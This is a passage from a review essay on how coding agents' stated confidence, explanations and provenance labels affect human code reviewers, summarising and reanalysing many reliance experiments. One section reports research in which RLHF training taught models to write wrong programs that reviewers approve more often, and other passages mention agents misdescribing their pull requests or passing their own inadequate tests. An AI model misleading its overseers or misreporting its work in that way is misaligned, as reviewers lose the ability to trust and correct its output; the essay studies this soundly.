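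The experiments described so far gave people little or nothing to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put participants in a position closer to a code reviewer's. They asked 208 crowdworkers to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with a certainty figure and two evidence documents, which participants could open in the same window. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They had five minutes per claim and received a flat £4.50, so accuracy did not affect their pay.

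Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Stated certainty accounted for about 21% of the variation in their choices that other factors did not explain (a partial eta squared of 0.21). The difference between correct and incorrect verdicts was more than twice as large, with 73.4% and 35.7% used. Those two rates correspond to a d' of about 1.0 by the formulas given earlier, so with evidence at hand people could distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones moderately well.

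The 16-point effect of certainty is hard to interpret. Each claim had a fixed certainty, which the researchers took from the model's own probabilities, and they chose the eight claims to cover the combinations they needed. Claims with low certainty may therefore have had more contradictory evidence, which participants could read for themselves. Low certainty also meant less than 50%. In one example, the AI judged a claim about windmills to be false with "31%" certainty. Taken literally, that figure means the claim is more likely to be true, so a sensible reader would hesitate to use the verdict. The averages also combine correct and incorrect verdicts, so they show that participants agreed more with high-certainty verdicts, but not whether high certainty improved their decisions.

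Explaining the AI's uncertainty may also have weakened the effect of its stated certainty. The gap between high and low certainty was 21 points for people who saw only the number and 12 points for people who also read an explanation, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant and could be chance. The explanations clearly reduced checking. 83% of people without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Similarly, an agent's detailed account of its patch could plausibly discourage reviewers from reading the code.

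### A trial of three interventions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to curb over-reliance, with 400 participants and two tasks. The tasks were answering logic questions from the LSAT, the admissions test for American law schools, and estimating the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made the LSAT advice correct half the time. Participants earned $1.28, plus a bonus of up to $0.26 for accuracy.

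A control group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers used red or pink to highlight the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. Others have tried this technique in code editors. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

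The first two rows of the table show how often people answering the LSAT questions switched to the advice when it differed from their first answer. The other two rows show the results of applying the earlier formulas to those rates.

| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Switched to incorrect advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
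| Sensitivity (d') | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

People in the control group could hardly distinguish good advice from bad. Highlighting made people noticeably more reluctant to switch but barely improved their ability to tell the two apart. They took less bad advice, which would count as a success if only over-reliance were measured. They apparently took less good advice too, although that drop was not statistically significant.

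The disclaimer did better, even though it was a single sentence that was the same on every question. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit. To compare good and bad reliance, they divided the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to incorrect advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But that was the only significant result among twelve comparisons of the ratio across the two tasks, and one such result in twelve could easily be luck. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

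None of the interventions in the bean-counting task improved the balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice. Leaving out the final answer reduced the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but also reduced the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. Some people probably decided that doing the arithmetic themselves wasn't worth the effort.

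Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in either task. On the LSAT questions, participants got 36.0% right alone and 46.1% right after seeing the advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always chosen the correct answer when either their own answer or the advice was correct, so they missed more than half of the possible gain through poor choices about when to switch.

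### Confidence in one's own answer

Advice can also change how confident people feel. On the LSAT questions, Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the advice. Across all four groups, confidence rose more when people had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one (p = 0.02).

Highlighting, which was meant to convey the model's doubt, was the only condition in which this pattern of misplaced confidence was significant on its own (p = 0.03). The researchers did not tell participants how they had chosen the highlighted words. A word's low probability means that the model could well have used a different one, which may have no bearing on whether its conclusion is right. Participants may have assumed that the model was sure of a conclusion if it was not highlighted. However, the test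 compared right and wrong choices within one group, so it does not establish that highlighting made people's confidence less accurate than ordinary advice would have.

With the disclaimer, by contrast, people who switched to incorrect advice gained less confidence than those who switched to correct advice (p = 0.04). Leaving the answer out helped in a similar way in the bean-counting task, where confidence rose more after right choices than after wrong ones.

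Simply having access to advice may make people more confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which people could decline to answer. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they could have answered correctly on their own. They also reported higher confidence.

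Code reviewers can ask for more time, or for a colleague who knows that part of the system, which is the closest equivalent to answering "I don't know." If an agent's fluent description makes reviewers less likely to do either, the record will show a quick approval by someone who felt sure. Surveying reviewers wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would sincerely report having understood the change.

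### How much applies to code review

The trivia experiments probably overstate how much wording would sway a code reviewer. Marvin's players could not see or check the answer, and they could look it up without penalty. A reviewer has the code, the tests and often a working copy of the program. Players also saw confident and hedged phrases in the same session, which made the contrast obvious, whereas a reviewer may see many pull requests in a row that all claim success.

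The fact-checking experiment supports this view. In an early version, Warren and colleagues gave participants unlimited time and asked whether each claim was true. In the first three trial sessions, participants often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. They engaged with it only after the researchers added a time limit and changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction. A reviewer with the time and skill to check a patch thoroughly may likewise have little need for the agent's opinion of it.

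But people check more often when checking is easy. Almost two-thirds of participants in the main experiment opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to evidence on other websites, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time. A pull request page shows the reviewer the changed lines. Running the program usually takes more effort, and recreating the customer's original problem takes even more. An agent's confidence probably matters least for errors that are visible in the changed lines, and most for errors that appear only when someone runs the code under unusual conditions.

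Running the code doesn't always show whether it works. In the FEATUREARC tests, agents often wrote code that passed their own tests but didn't work, so a reviewer who reruns an agent's tests still has to judge whether they test the right thing. A reviewer who doesn't know the requirements well is in much the same position as a trivia player when making that judgment.

Questioning the agent may not help such a reviewer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people discussed them with the AI and were already confident of the true answer. The developer who asks whether the invoice fix covers other time zones would therefore benefit mainly if they already had a fair idea of the answer.

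Distrust also has different consequences in code review. A trivia player who distrusted Marvin scored zero and moved on, but a reviewer who distrusts an agent may lose an hour while a colleague waits for the change. Reviewers might therefore accept a hedged patch more often than players accepted a hedged answer, so the experiments could overestimate how much hedging would help.

Better hedging would not necessarily improve reviews either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a situation in which information about an AI's confidence failed to improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. If an agent hedges on a patch that changes how two processes share memory, the reviewer knows where to look, but may be no better than the agent at finding the bug.

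## Experiments with developers judging code

In a small group of experiments closer to code review, developers or computing students accepted, rejected, rated or repaired real code. Most varied the code's supposed author, its complexity, or how much explanation came with it. Only a few varied anything close to stated confidence.

### Complex code and the AI label

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested how people handle code revisions, their term for replacement lines of code proposed in answer to a reviewer's comment. On platforms such as GitHub, others can accept these revisions with a single click. The researchers asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. Each participant saw either simple or complex code, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.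 Some revisions were correct and others were not, so the researchers could count mistaken acceptances and mistaken rejections separately. The design is close to the four-cell test described earlier, with a provenance label in place of stated confidence.

Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no statistical evidence that it mattered more for complex code than for simple code. Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to increase reviewers' mental load and uncertainty, making them rely on rules of thumb and on whatever suggestion was available.

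The increase in mistaken acceptances fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that people find bugs harder to see in complex code. We need to know how often reviewers accepted correct revisions to tell which is right. In the invented figures below, reviewers accept 30% of incorrect revisions when the code is simple and 45% when it is complex.

| | Accept correct revisions | Accept incorrect revisions | Sensitivity (d') | Threshold (c) |
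|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple code | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Complex code, if reviewers lean on the suggestion | 90% | 45% | 1.41 | −0.58 |
| Complex code, if reviewers cannot see the bugs | 70% | 45% | 0.65 | −0.20 |

If reviewers rely on the suggestion, their threshold for accepting revisions falls, and they accept more of both the correct and the buggy ones. This looks like deference, unlike a fall in sensitivity, which happens when reviewers can't see the bugs and so wrongly accept and wrongly reject more revisions.

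The result for the label is also less conclusive than it sounds. If half of the participants judged an incorrect revision, and half of those saw each label, there were about 96 people per label. With acceptance near 50%, the two groups would have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Testing whether the label mattered more for complex code would split these people into four groups of about 48, and the label's effect would have to differ by about 28 points between complex and simpler code. The experiment therefore makes a very large label effect unlikely, but reviewers could still accept AI-labelled revisions five or ten points more or less often than human-labelled ones.

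Reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said they were less willing to accept revisions without further explanation when an AI rather than a human had written them, even when the automated checks had passed. They may act on that reluctance less than they think, or only for changes bigger than a one-click revision.

### Earlier experiments with machine labels

*Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment by Ford and colleagues in which people deciding whether to accept a pull request also looked at information outside the code. A label could therefore plausibly affect reviewers' verdicts, as one did in an older experiment.

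Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, had 37 computer science students review pull requests inside a brain scanner with a built-in eye tracker. The researchers took 60 real pull requests, kept the code and commit messages, and changed the listed author to a man, a woman or a machine. Different students saw the same pull request with different authors. Each student saw the author's profile for five seconds, then the pull request for 25 seconds, and pressed a button to accept or reject it.

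The students were less likely to accept pull requests they thought a machine had written and more likely to accept those they thought a woman had written (p < 0.05). According to Rahman and colleagues, the effect of the machine label was small. The students acknowledged being biased against machines, but not being biased by gender. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* reports that some defended the bias against machines by calling the machine's code too complex and hard to understand, although people had written it. This is a reason to be cautious about reviewers' explanations of their own decisions.

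The two experiments may not conflict. If every student judged all 60 pull requests, Huang and colleagues collected 2,220 verdicts. If a third of those were about machine-labelled changes, a gap of four or five points could be statistically significant, at least if each verdict counts as independent. The same gap would be undetectable among 385 people who each judged one revision.

The experiments also differed in ways that could have changed the size of the effect. A student with 25 seconds to judge unfamiliar C or C++ code had little to judge by except the author, whose profile had just filled the screen. The students also saw the author change from one pull request to the next, which would have drawn their attention to authorship, whereas each of Singh's participants saw only one kind of label. "Machine" also meant something different in 2020, when it suggested an automated program repair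 tool, software that generates candidate bug fixes and that many developers were reluctant to use. By the later experiment, many reviewers would have used AI coding tools themselves.

A smaller experiment from the same university gave reviewers much more time. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, asked ten students to judge six bug fixes for a Java program that draws charts, with up to ten minutes for each. The students could browse the whole project but could not use the debugger. The researchers randomly attributed three of the fixes to the repair tool jGenProg and three to an invented programmer, David Gilbert.

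The students were slightly less likely to accept the fixes attributed to the programmer, but with 30 verdicts for each label, the difference would have had to be about 25 percentage points to be significant, and it was not. They spent more effort on the surrounding code when they thought a person had written the fix, and on the tests when they thought a machine had. They rated the programmer's fixes as more readable but the tool's fixes as better overall, and said they would rather trust the tool with a critical task.

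The evidence for the shift in attention is mixed. Students paid significantly more attention to the code of fixes labelled as human when this difference was tested on its own. But for the overall pattern, Bertram and colleagues report an F statistic of 2.149 with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05. Those figures give a p-value of about 0.2, so either the paper contains a misprint or the overall pattern was not significant.

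A third experiment had a similar result for checking. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared how 28 students worked in a laboratory when they knew that a language model had written the code and when they didn't. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that knowing this made the students search and verify more, which gave them more evidence for their repairs but also increased their mental workload. The students had to find out what was wrong with short pieces of code to fix them. A reviewer who can click "approve" may not make the same effort.

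A provenance label may therefore change how people check code even if it hardly changes how often they accept it. Whether this helps depends on what they check. In the Java experiment, the tests belonged to the project, so it made sense to check them. A coding agent may have written the tests itself, in which case passing them is weak evidence that the code is correct. A reviewer who responded to an AI label by reading the agent's tests more closely and the code less closely could miss a bug despite taking more care.

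None of this shows how reviewers respond to confidence. A team that knows every patch comes from the same agent learns nothing more from the label, but the agent's wording may still vary between patches. Reviewers could also be sceptical of all AI-written code and still accept patches more often when the agent describes them confidently than when it hedges.

### A score beside the code

Code analysis tools often display scores, including for how easy the code is to understand. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2021), in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, tested whether such a score anchors developers' own ratings. They showed developers pieces of code with a comprehensibility score, then asked them to rate how understandable the code was. The displayed score had a large effect on the ratings but did not detectably change how quickly or accurately the developers answered questions about what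 the code did.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a "confidence: 95%" label on developers. Encouragingly, the score changed their opinion of the code without making them noticeably worse at understanding it. But a developer who understands each line of the invoice fix still has to decide whether four changed lines are enough, and a confidence score could influence that decision even if it doesn't affect their understanding.

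Rating how comprehensible code is resembles reviewing a patch only in part. Comprehensibility is partly a matter of taste, so someone with no strong view loses little by staying near the displayed score. Whether a patch works is a matter of fact, and a reviewer can often partly check it by running the code. A displayed number might therefore influence reviewers less, especially when they have a failing test. It might influence them more when they can check the patch only by reasoning through a case that no test covers.

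A tool can mark the parts of a patch that are likely to be wrong instead of giving the whole patch one score. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of doing this with 30 programmers using AI code completions. One version highlighted the pieces of code that the model had given the lowest probability. The other highlighted the pieces that a separate model predicted a programmer would need to edit.

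Highlighting the predicted edits helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes. Highlighting the low-probability code was no better than highlighting nothing. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) also notes a finding that highlighting low-probability code did not change programmers' behaviour.

As in the law-exam experiment, the probabilities were likely a poor guide to correctness. A model may even assign a high probability to an incorrect comparison if the mistake is a common one. The programmers seem to have ignored the highlights, perhaps because they could see that much of the marked code was harmless.

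The predicted edits worked better because they pointed to something a person could act on. In the invoice case, a mark on the date comparison shows the reviewer which line to think about, while "95% confident" gives them nothing to do. This advantage depends on the marks being right. If the bug is in a function the agent never changed, highlighting the date comparison could keep the reviewer's attention away from it. The programmers were also completing and editing code themselves, so the experiment measured how well they worked with suggestions, not whether they would approve someone else's finished patch.

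### Explanations and agreement

An agent usually supports its claim of success by explaining what it changed and why. The closest experiment used an AI reviewer instead of an AI author. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, recruited 34 people with programming experience through an online panel, about half of whom worked as developers. Participants judged nine small pull requests from a public collection of Python algorithms. GPT-4o had reviewed each pull request and recommended accepting or rejecting it.

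Participants saw three of the changes with only the AI's recommendation and three with the recommendation and a list of review comments. For the other three, they also saw highlighted code and could hover over a highlight to read a detailed explanation.

| | Recommendation only | With comments | With comments and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
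| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Average time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

People trusted the system most when it gave detailed explanations, but agreed with it most often when it gave only comments. Two of these differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Compared with the recommendation alone, trust was higher with detailed explanations and agreement was higher with comments. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and the differences in time were not significant.

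Gao and colleagues suggest that the drop may be real, because detailed explanations give a reviewer more to object to. Every participant comment that disagreed with the AI's reasoning, or expressed uncertainty about it, came from the detailed-explanation condition. One person found the AI's argument plausible but noticed that its recommendation contradicted the argument, and accepted a change the AI had advised rejecting.

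The timings make it unlikely that most people read everything. The comments averaged 320 words and the detailed explanations another 473. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading both would take over three minutes without looking at the code, but the median participant spent 130 seconds on each change. The extra trust may therefore have come partly from the highlights or the presence of an explanation, rather than its content.

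The AI's recommendation always matched the project's own decision, so participants who agreed with the AI were also right by the experiment's standard. The agreement figures are therefore not evidence of deference. The comments named real features of the code, such as missing error handling, and may have helped people reach the correct verdict. No participant saw a wrong recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether the same comments would have led them to accept a bad patch. Participants also never judged a change without the AI, so it is unclear how much the recommendation alone, without comments, influenced them.

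A fault in the program that assigned pull requests to conditions also made some pairings more common than others, so some of the differences in the table may reflect the pull requests rather than the explanations.

Participants had to justify each verdict in writing. They mostly wrote about readability and correctness, and only 3.4% of their reasons concerned the AI. One participant who mentioned it admitted to relying on a gut feeling and said they would have liked to run the code. When participants saw only the AI's recommendation, they agreed with it two-thirds of the time, but nobody mentioned the AI. The written reasons therefore would not show whether the AI influenced participants who didn't mention it.

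People's confidence in their own checking can be just as hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 accounts by researchers who had used AI to write code for their work. The researchers' confidence in evaluating the code was more closely associated with their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task than with the checks they reported, with which it had no reliable association. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

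Trust scores are therefore a poor substitute for measuring verdicts. A firm that tests two formats for its agent's pull requests and keeps the one developers trust more could choose the one that leads to more mistaken approvals, without being able to tell from the scores.

### Code that wins approval by itself

The experiments so far kept the code the same and changed something around it, but an AI can also learn to write code that people approve more readily. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. They gave people limited time to judge whether programs were correct, using programs the same model wrote before and after this training.

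Rewarding the model for human approval did not make it better at the programming tasks, but it made the model's mistakes harder to catch. People's approval rate for incorrect programs rose by about 18 percentage points after the training. Nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone, but a wrong program that looks right gets the same approval as a correct one.

This is over-reliance without deference, and the most likely change is a drop in sensitivity. An experiment that kept the code fixed and varied only the agent's wording would not detect this effect.

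However, the two problems could make each other worse. A confident description probably matters most when reviewers can't tell from the code whether it is correct, and training that makes bad patches look better would make this happen more often. It is uncertain how much of this applies to current agents, because the experiment used older models, short programming problems, and evaluators working under a time limit.

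### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied a coding agent's stated confidence while developers reviewed whole pull requests. Rahman and colleagues compare eight earlier studies of trust, validation and review with their own survey, and none of the nine varies how sure an agent sounds. Such an experiment may exist in a company's internal research or in a paper too new to be widely known, but for now any estimate of the effect on real reviewers has to be inferred.

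Project records can't fill the gap, but they offer limited evidence about how projects treat pull requests with false descriptions. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) identified 406 agent pull requests whose descriptions were seriously inconsistent with the code. Projects accepted 28.3% of them, compared with 80.0% of the 22,841 pull requests with more consistent descriptions. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the number of files, the type of task and the agent.

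That could mean reviewers catch false claims and punish them. But the inconsistent pull requests also received fewer reviews on average (0.42, against 0.74), so maintainers may have closed many of them without looking closely. An agent that describes its work badly may also have done the work badly. This kind of falsehood is also relatively easy to spot. If a description mentions a new test that doesn't exist, the reviewer can see that from the list of changed files. A claim like "Fixes the missing invoice" is harder to check, because it can be false even when the description matches every changed line.

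An experimenter would have to separate how confident the agent sounds from the facts it claims. "All tests pass" sounds more confident than "this should work", but it also contains a fact that the reviewer can check, and a reviewer who gives it more weight may be responding to that fact. The two descriptions being compared should therefore make the same factual claims about the change and differ only in how sure they sound. This is difficult because some hedges also contain useful information. "I haven't checked customers west of the server" names a particular risk and shows the reviewer where to look, unlike a general hedge such as "I'm not certain this is right". Both lower the agent's stated confidence, but they could affect the review quite differently, so it would be worth testing them separately.

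The most useful experiment would compare an agent's usual unhedged claims with hedged ones, since people tend to read a plain claim as a confident one. Developers who rarely see an agent hedge might react strongly at first, so a short experiment could overstate the effect hedging would have after a few months.

Such an experiment would also have to be fairly large. If reviewers accepted 30% of incorrect patches when the agent hedged and 40% when it sounded sure, researchers would need about 350 verdicts on incorrect patches at each level of confidence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding as many verdicts on correct patches would bring the total to 1,400. At ten minutes a verdict, the time that Bertram and colleagues allowed, the reviewing would take over 230 hours. Experiments on code review are often much smaller. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), which reports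 a trial in which reviewers could start from an AI-written review, lists earlier experiments with 36 and 85 reviews, and one in which 183 students completed 915.

If each developer reviewed ten patches, the experiment would need about 140 developers, or somewhat more because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. But a developer who saw both confident and hedged descriptions would soon notice the contrast, as the students in the scanner could notice the changing authors. Giving each developer only one patch would avoid that problem but require 1,400 developers. A compromise would be to give each developer several patches from an agent that always sounds equally sure, which is also closer to what reviewers experience at work.

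## Experiments on who judges first

In the developer experiments described so far, people saw the AI's label, score or explanation before or alongside the code. A team could instead ask reviewers to judge the code first, then show them the agent's account.

Having reviewers record a verdict before they see the agent's claim can be expected to help partly because the claim can't anchor that verdict. Seeing the agent's account first can also narrow the search. For example, a reviewer might check the date comparison that the agent mentions and never look for a second faulty one.

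But people dislike reversing their decisions, so a reviewer who judges first may then ignore useful information from the agent. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even when the reversal improved the result.

### Radiologists and an AI's flags

Fogliato and colleagues tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red flag beside those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists did AI-first review, in which they saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight did independent-judgement-first review, in which they diagnosed the image alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their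 answers.

The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the other group. Much of that agreement was easy to reach because only 7% of the findings were present. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the other group 65%.

The 60% cut-off gives better evidence that the AI swayed people. The AI rates findings at 59% and 61% confidence as almost equally likely to be present, and the radiologists could see both numbers, so flagging only the higher one added no information. The AI-first group reported 48% of the findings just above the cut-off and 20% of those just below it. The group that diagnosed first reported 40% and 25%. These radiologists made nearly all their diagnoses without seeing a flag, so their 15-point gap probably reflects differences between the findings themselves. That leaves about 13 points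 of the AI-first group's 28-point gap, which look like deference to the flag. A coding tool that turned a 61% confidence score into a green "ready to merge" badge could have a similar effect.

Order mattered little for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged such findings, the two groups reported 67% and 65% of them, compared with 76% and 65% of less serious ones. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may put more effort into critical findings, though they chose this comparison only after seeing their results. Code reviewers may likewise be harder to sway on a change to a payment system than on a change to a settings page.

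The experiment was small. The researchers estimated beforehand that it had about a 60% chance of detecting the difference in agreement they were looking for, and they counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant.

### Better decisions or fewer agreements

If judging first makes people more discerning, they should reject more of the AI's wrong answers and keep accepting its right ones. For the findings on which experts usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues report each group's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Each answer was a yes or a no, so a group that was 62% accurate when the AI was wrong agreed with it 38% of the time. The last two rows of the table come from applying the earlier formulas to those rates.

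| | AI first | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.06 | 1.97 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.72 | −0.57 |

Radiologists who diagnosed first were slightly less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but the differences are small enough to be chance. There was no sign that diagnosing first made them better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the diagnose-first group, while the AI alone scored 94%.

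Agreeing with the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong, can still improve accuracy if the AI is often wrong. In the table, diagnosing first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so the two orders are equally accurate when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. On the hard tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, GPT's patches worked 35% of the time, and judging first would raise accuracy by about two points. For an agent whose patches work 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by more than one point. These figures assume that reviewers would respond to a poor agent as the radiologists responded to a good AI, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't predict its size.

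The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. Many of the conflicting diagnoses they kept must have been wrong. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on 90%, and they disagreed on 11%. To be four points more accurate, the AI must have been right in about 7.5 of those 11 points, or roughly two-thirds of the disagreements.

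They may also have been less inclined to ask for help. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would consult a colleague 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the AI-first group, though that difference could be due to chance. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. This gap grew from under 10 percentage points in the first five images to about 30 in the last five, which suggests they increasingly treated the AI's output as an afterthought.

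Answering first does not always make people this stubborn. In the law-exam experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered alone before seeing any advice, yet when incorrect advice contradicted their answer, people in the control group switched to it 56% of the time. Participants had good reason to doubt their first answers because they got only 36% of the questions right on their own, whereas the radiologists had a median of nine years' experience.

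### Forcing people to think first

Most other experiments on who judges first have used people with no special training. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must think before relying on its advice. *Towards the New XAI* (2024), by Le, Miller and colleagues, describes four versions from this line of research. In the first three, people see the AI's recommendation only if they ask for it, only after answering the question themselves, or only after waiting 30 seconds. In the fourth, they see the AI's explanation but never its recommendation.

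Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. People tended to trust and like a system less when it helped them perform better. The benefit was also greater for people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, so requiring a first judgement may help less with the reviewers who most need prompting to think.

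Overall accuracy is a better guide to judgement than a drop in over-reliance, and the evidence that judging first improves accuracy is mixed. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) studied crowdworkers who made predictions with the help of an algorithm's risk assessment. According to Fogliato and colleagues, those who had to make their own prediction first did only marginally better. In a similar experiment in 2021, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found neither an anchoring effect nor a difference in accuracy. Le and colleagues add that people in the 2021 experiment were 65% more likely to revise their answers when they had answered first, the opposite of what one would expect from the radiologists.

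Le and colleagues tested giving people evidence without a recommendation, which avoids having to choose who judges first. Participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, some saw that evidence without the prediction, and some saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices. The last group made more accurate decisions than the other two. They over-relied on the AI less than people who saw the prediction, but under-relied on it slightly more.

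Each piece of evidence came with a weight, the logarithm of how much more likely that evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and a weight of zero means the evidence is uninformative. The same measure works for an agent's statements. The first agent in the earlier calculation was confident about 90% of its working patches and 72% of its failing ones, so its confident claims have a weight of log (0.90 / 0.72), or 0.22 using natural logarithms. Its hedges have a weight of log (0.10 / 0.28), or −1.03, so a hedge should move a reviewer almost five times as far in the other direction.

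Instead of a verdict, reviewers could ask an agent for this kind of evidence, such as a list of which cases it tested and which it did not. But the evidence in the house-price experiment came from a trustworthy source, a statistical model that computed the weights from sales data. An agent that misreports its success could also misreport its tests.

### AI summaries before or after the source

A recent shopping experiment separates the influence of an AI's text from the influence of the material it describes. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four products sold on Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants saw the product page first, then either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each stage. The researchers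 wrote a positive and a negative version of every summary that differed only in their judgements.

The AI summary moved people's attitudes an average of about 0.89 points towards the view it presented when they read it before the reviews, and 0.39 points when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. If code review works the same way, an agent's description will sway a reviewer more if they read it before the diff (the display of changed lines) than after, while the diff will matter about as much in either order.

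Two details make the result less worrying for code. Some of the drop may be sensible, because people learn less from a summary when they have just read reviews of the same product. The order also mattered mainly for negative summaries. The researchers' statistical model implies that negative summaries moved attitudes by about 1.48 points when read first and 0.62 when read second, while positive ones moved them by 0.30 and 0.16. The product page may already have given people such a good impression that a positive summary could hardly improve it. An agent's description of its own work is nearly always positive, so on these figures hiding it would make only a modest difference.

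People were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%.

### Starting a code review from an AI's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, reports the trial with professional developers that comes closest to testing whether it matters who judges first. The AI in the trial reviewed code and criticised it, whereas a coding agent writes code and recommends it in its description. A developer who deferred to the AI reviewer would therefore ask for more changes instead of approving too much code.

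The 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience, completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the code, from duplicated routines to faulty logic. In a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review written by ChatGPT, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the rest, they started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers had written that review but presented it as AI-generated.

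| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. (The paper also reports averages of 8.8 issues supplied and 7.1 kept, or 81%. The higher figure may be an average of each review's percentage.) Many of ChatGPT's points were reasonable, if minor, and the researchers planted no false comments, so the high rate does not necessarily show over-reliance. Two outside developers rated the severity of the extra issues on a three-point scale. ChatGPT's averaged 1.6 and the reviewers' own averaged 1.8, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

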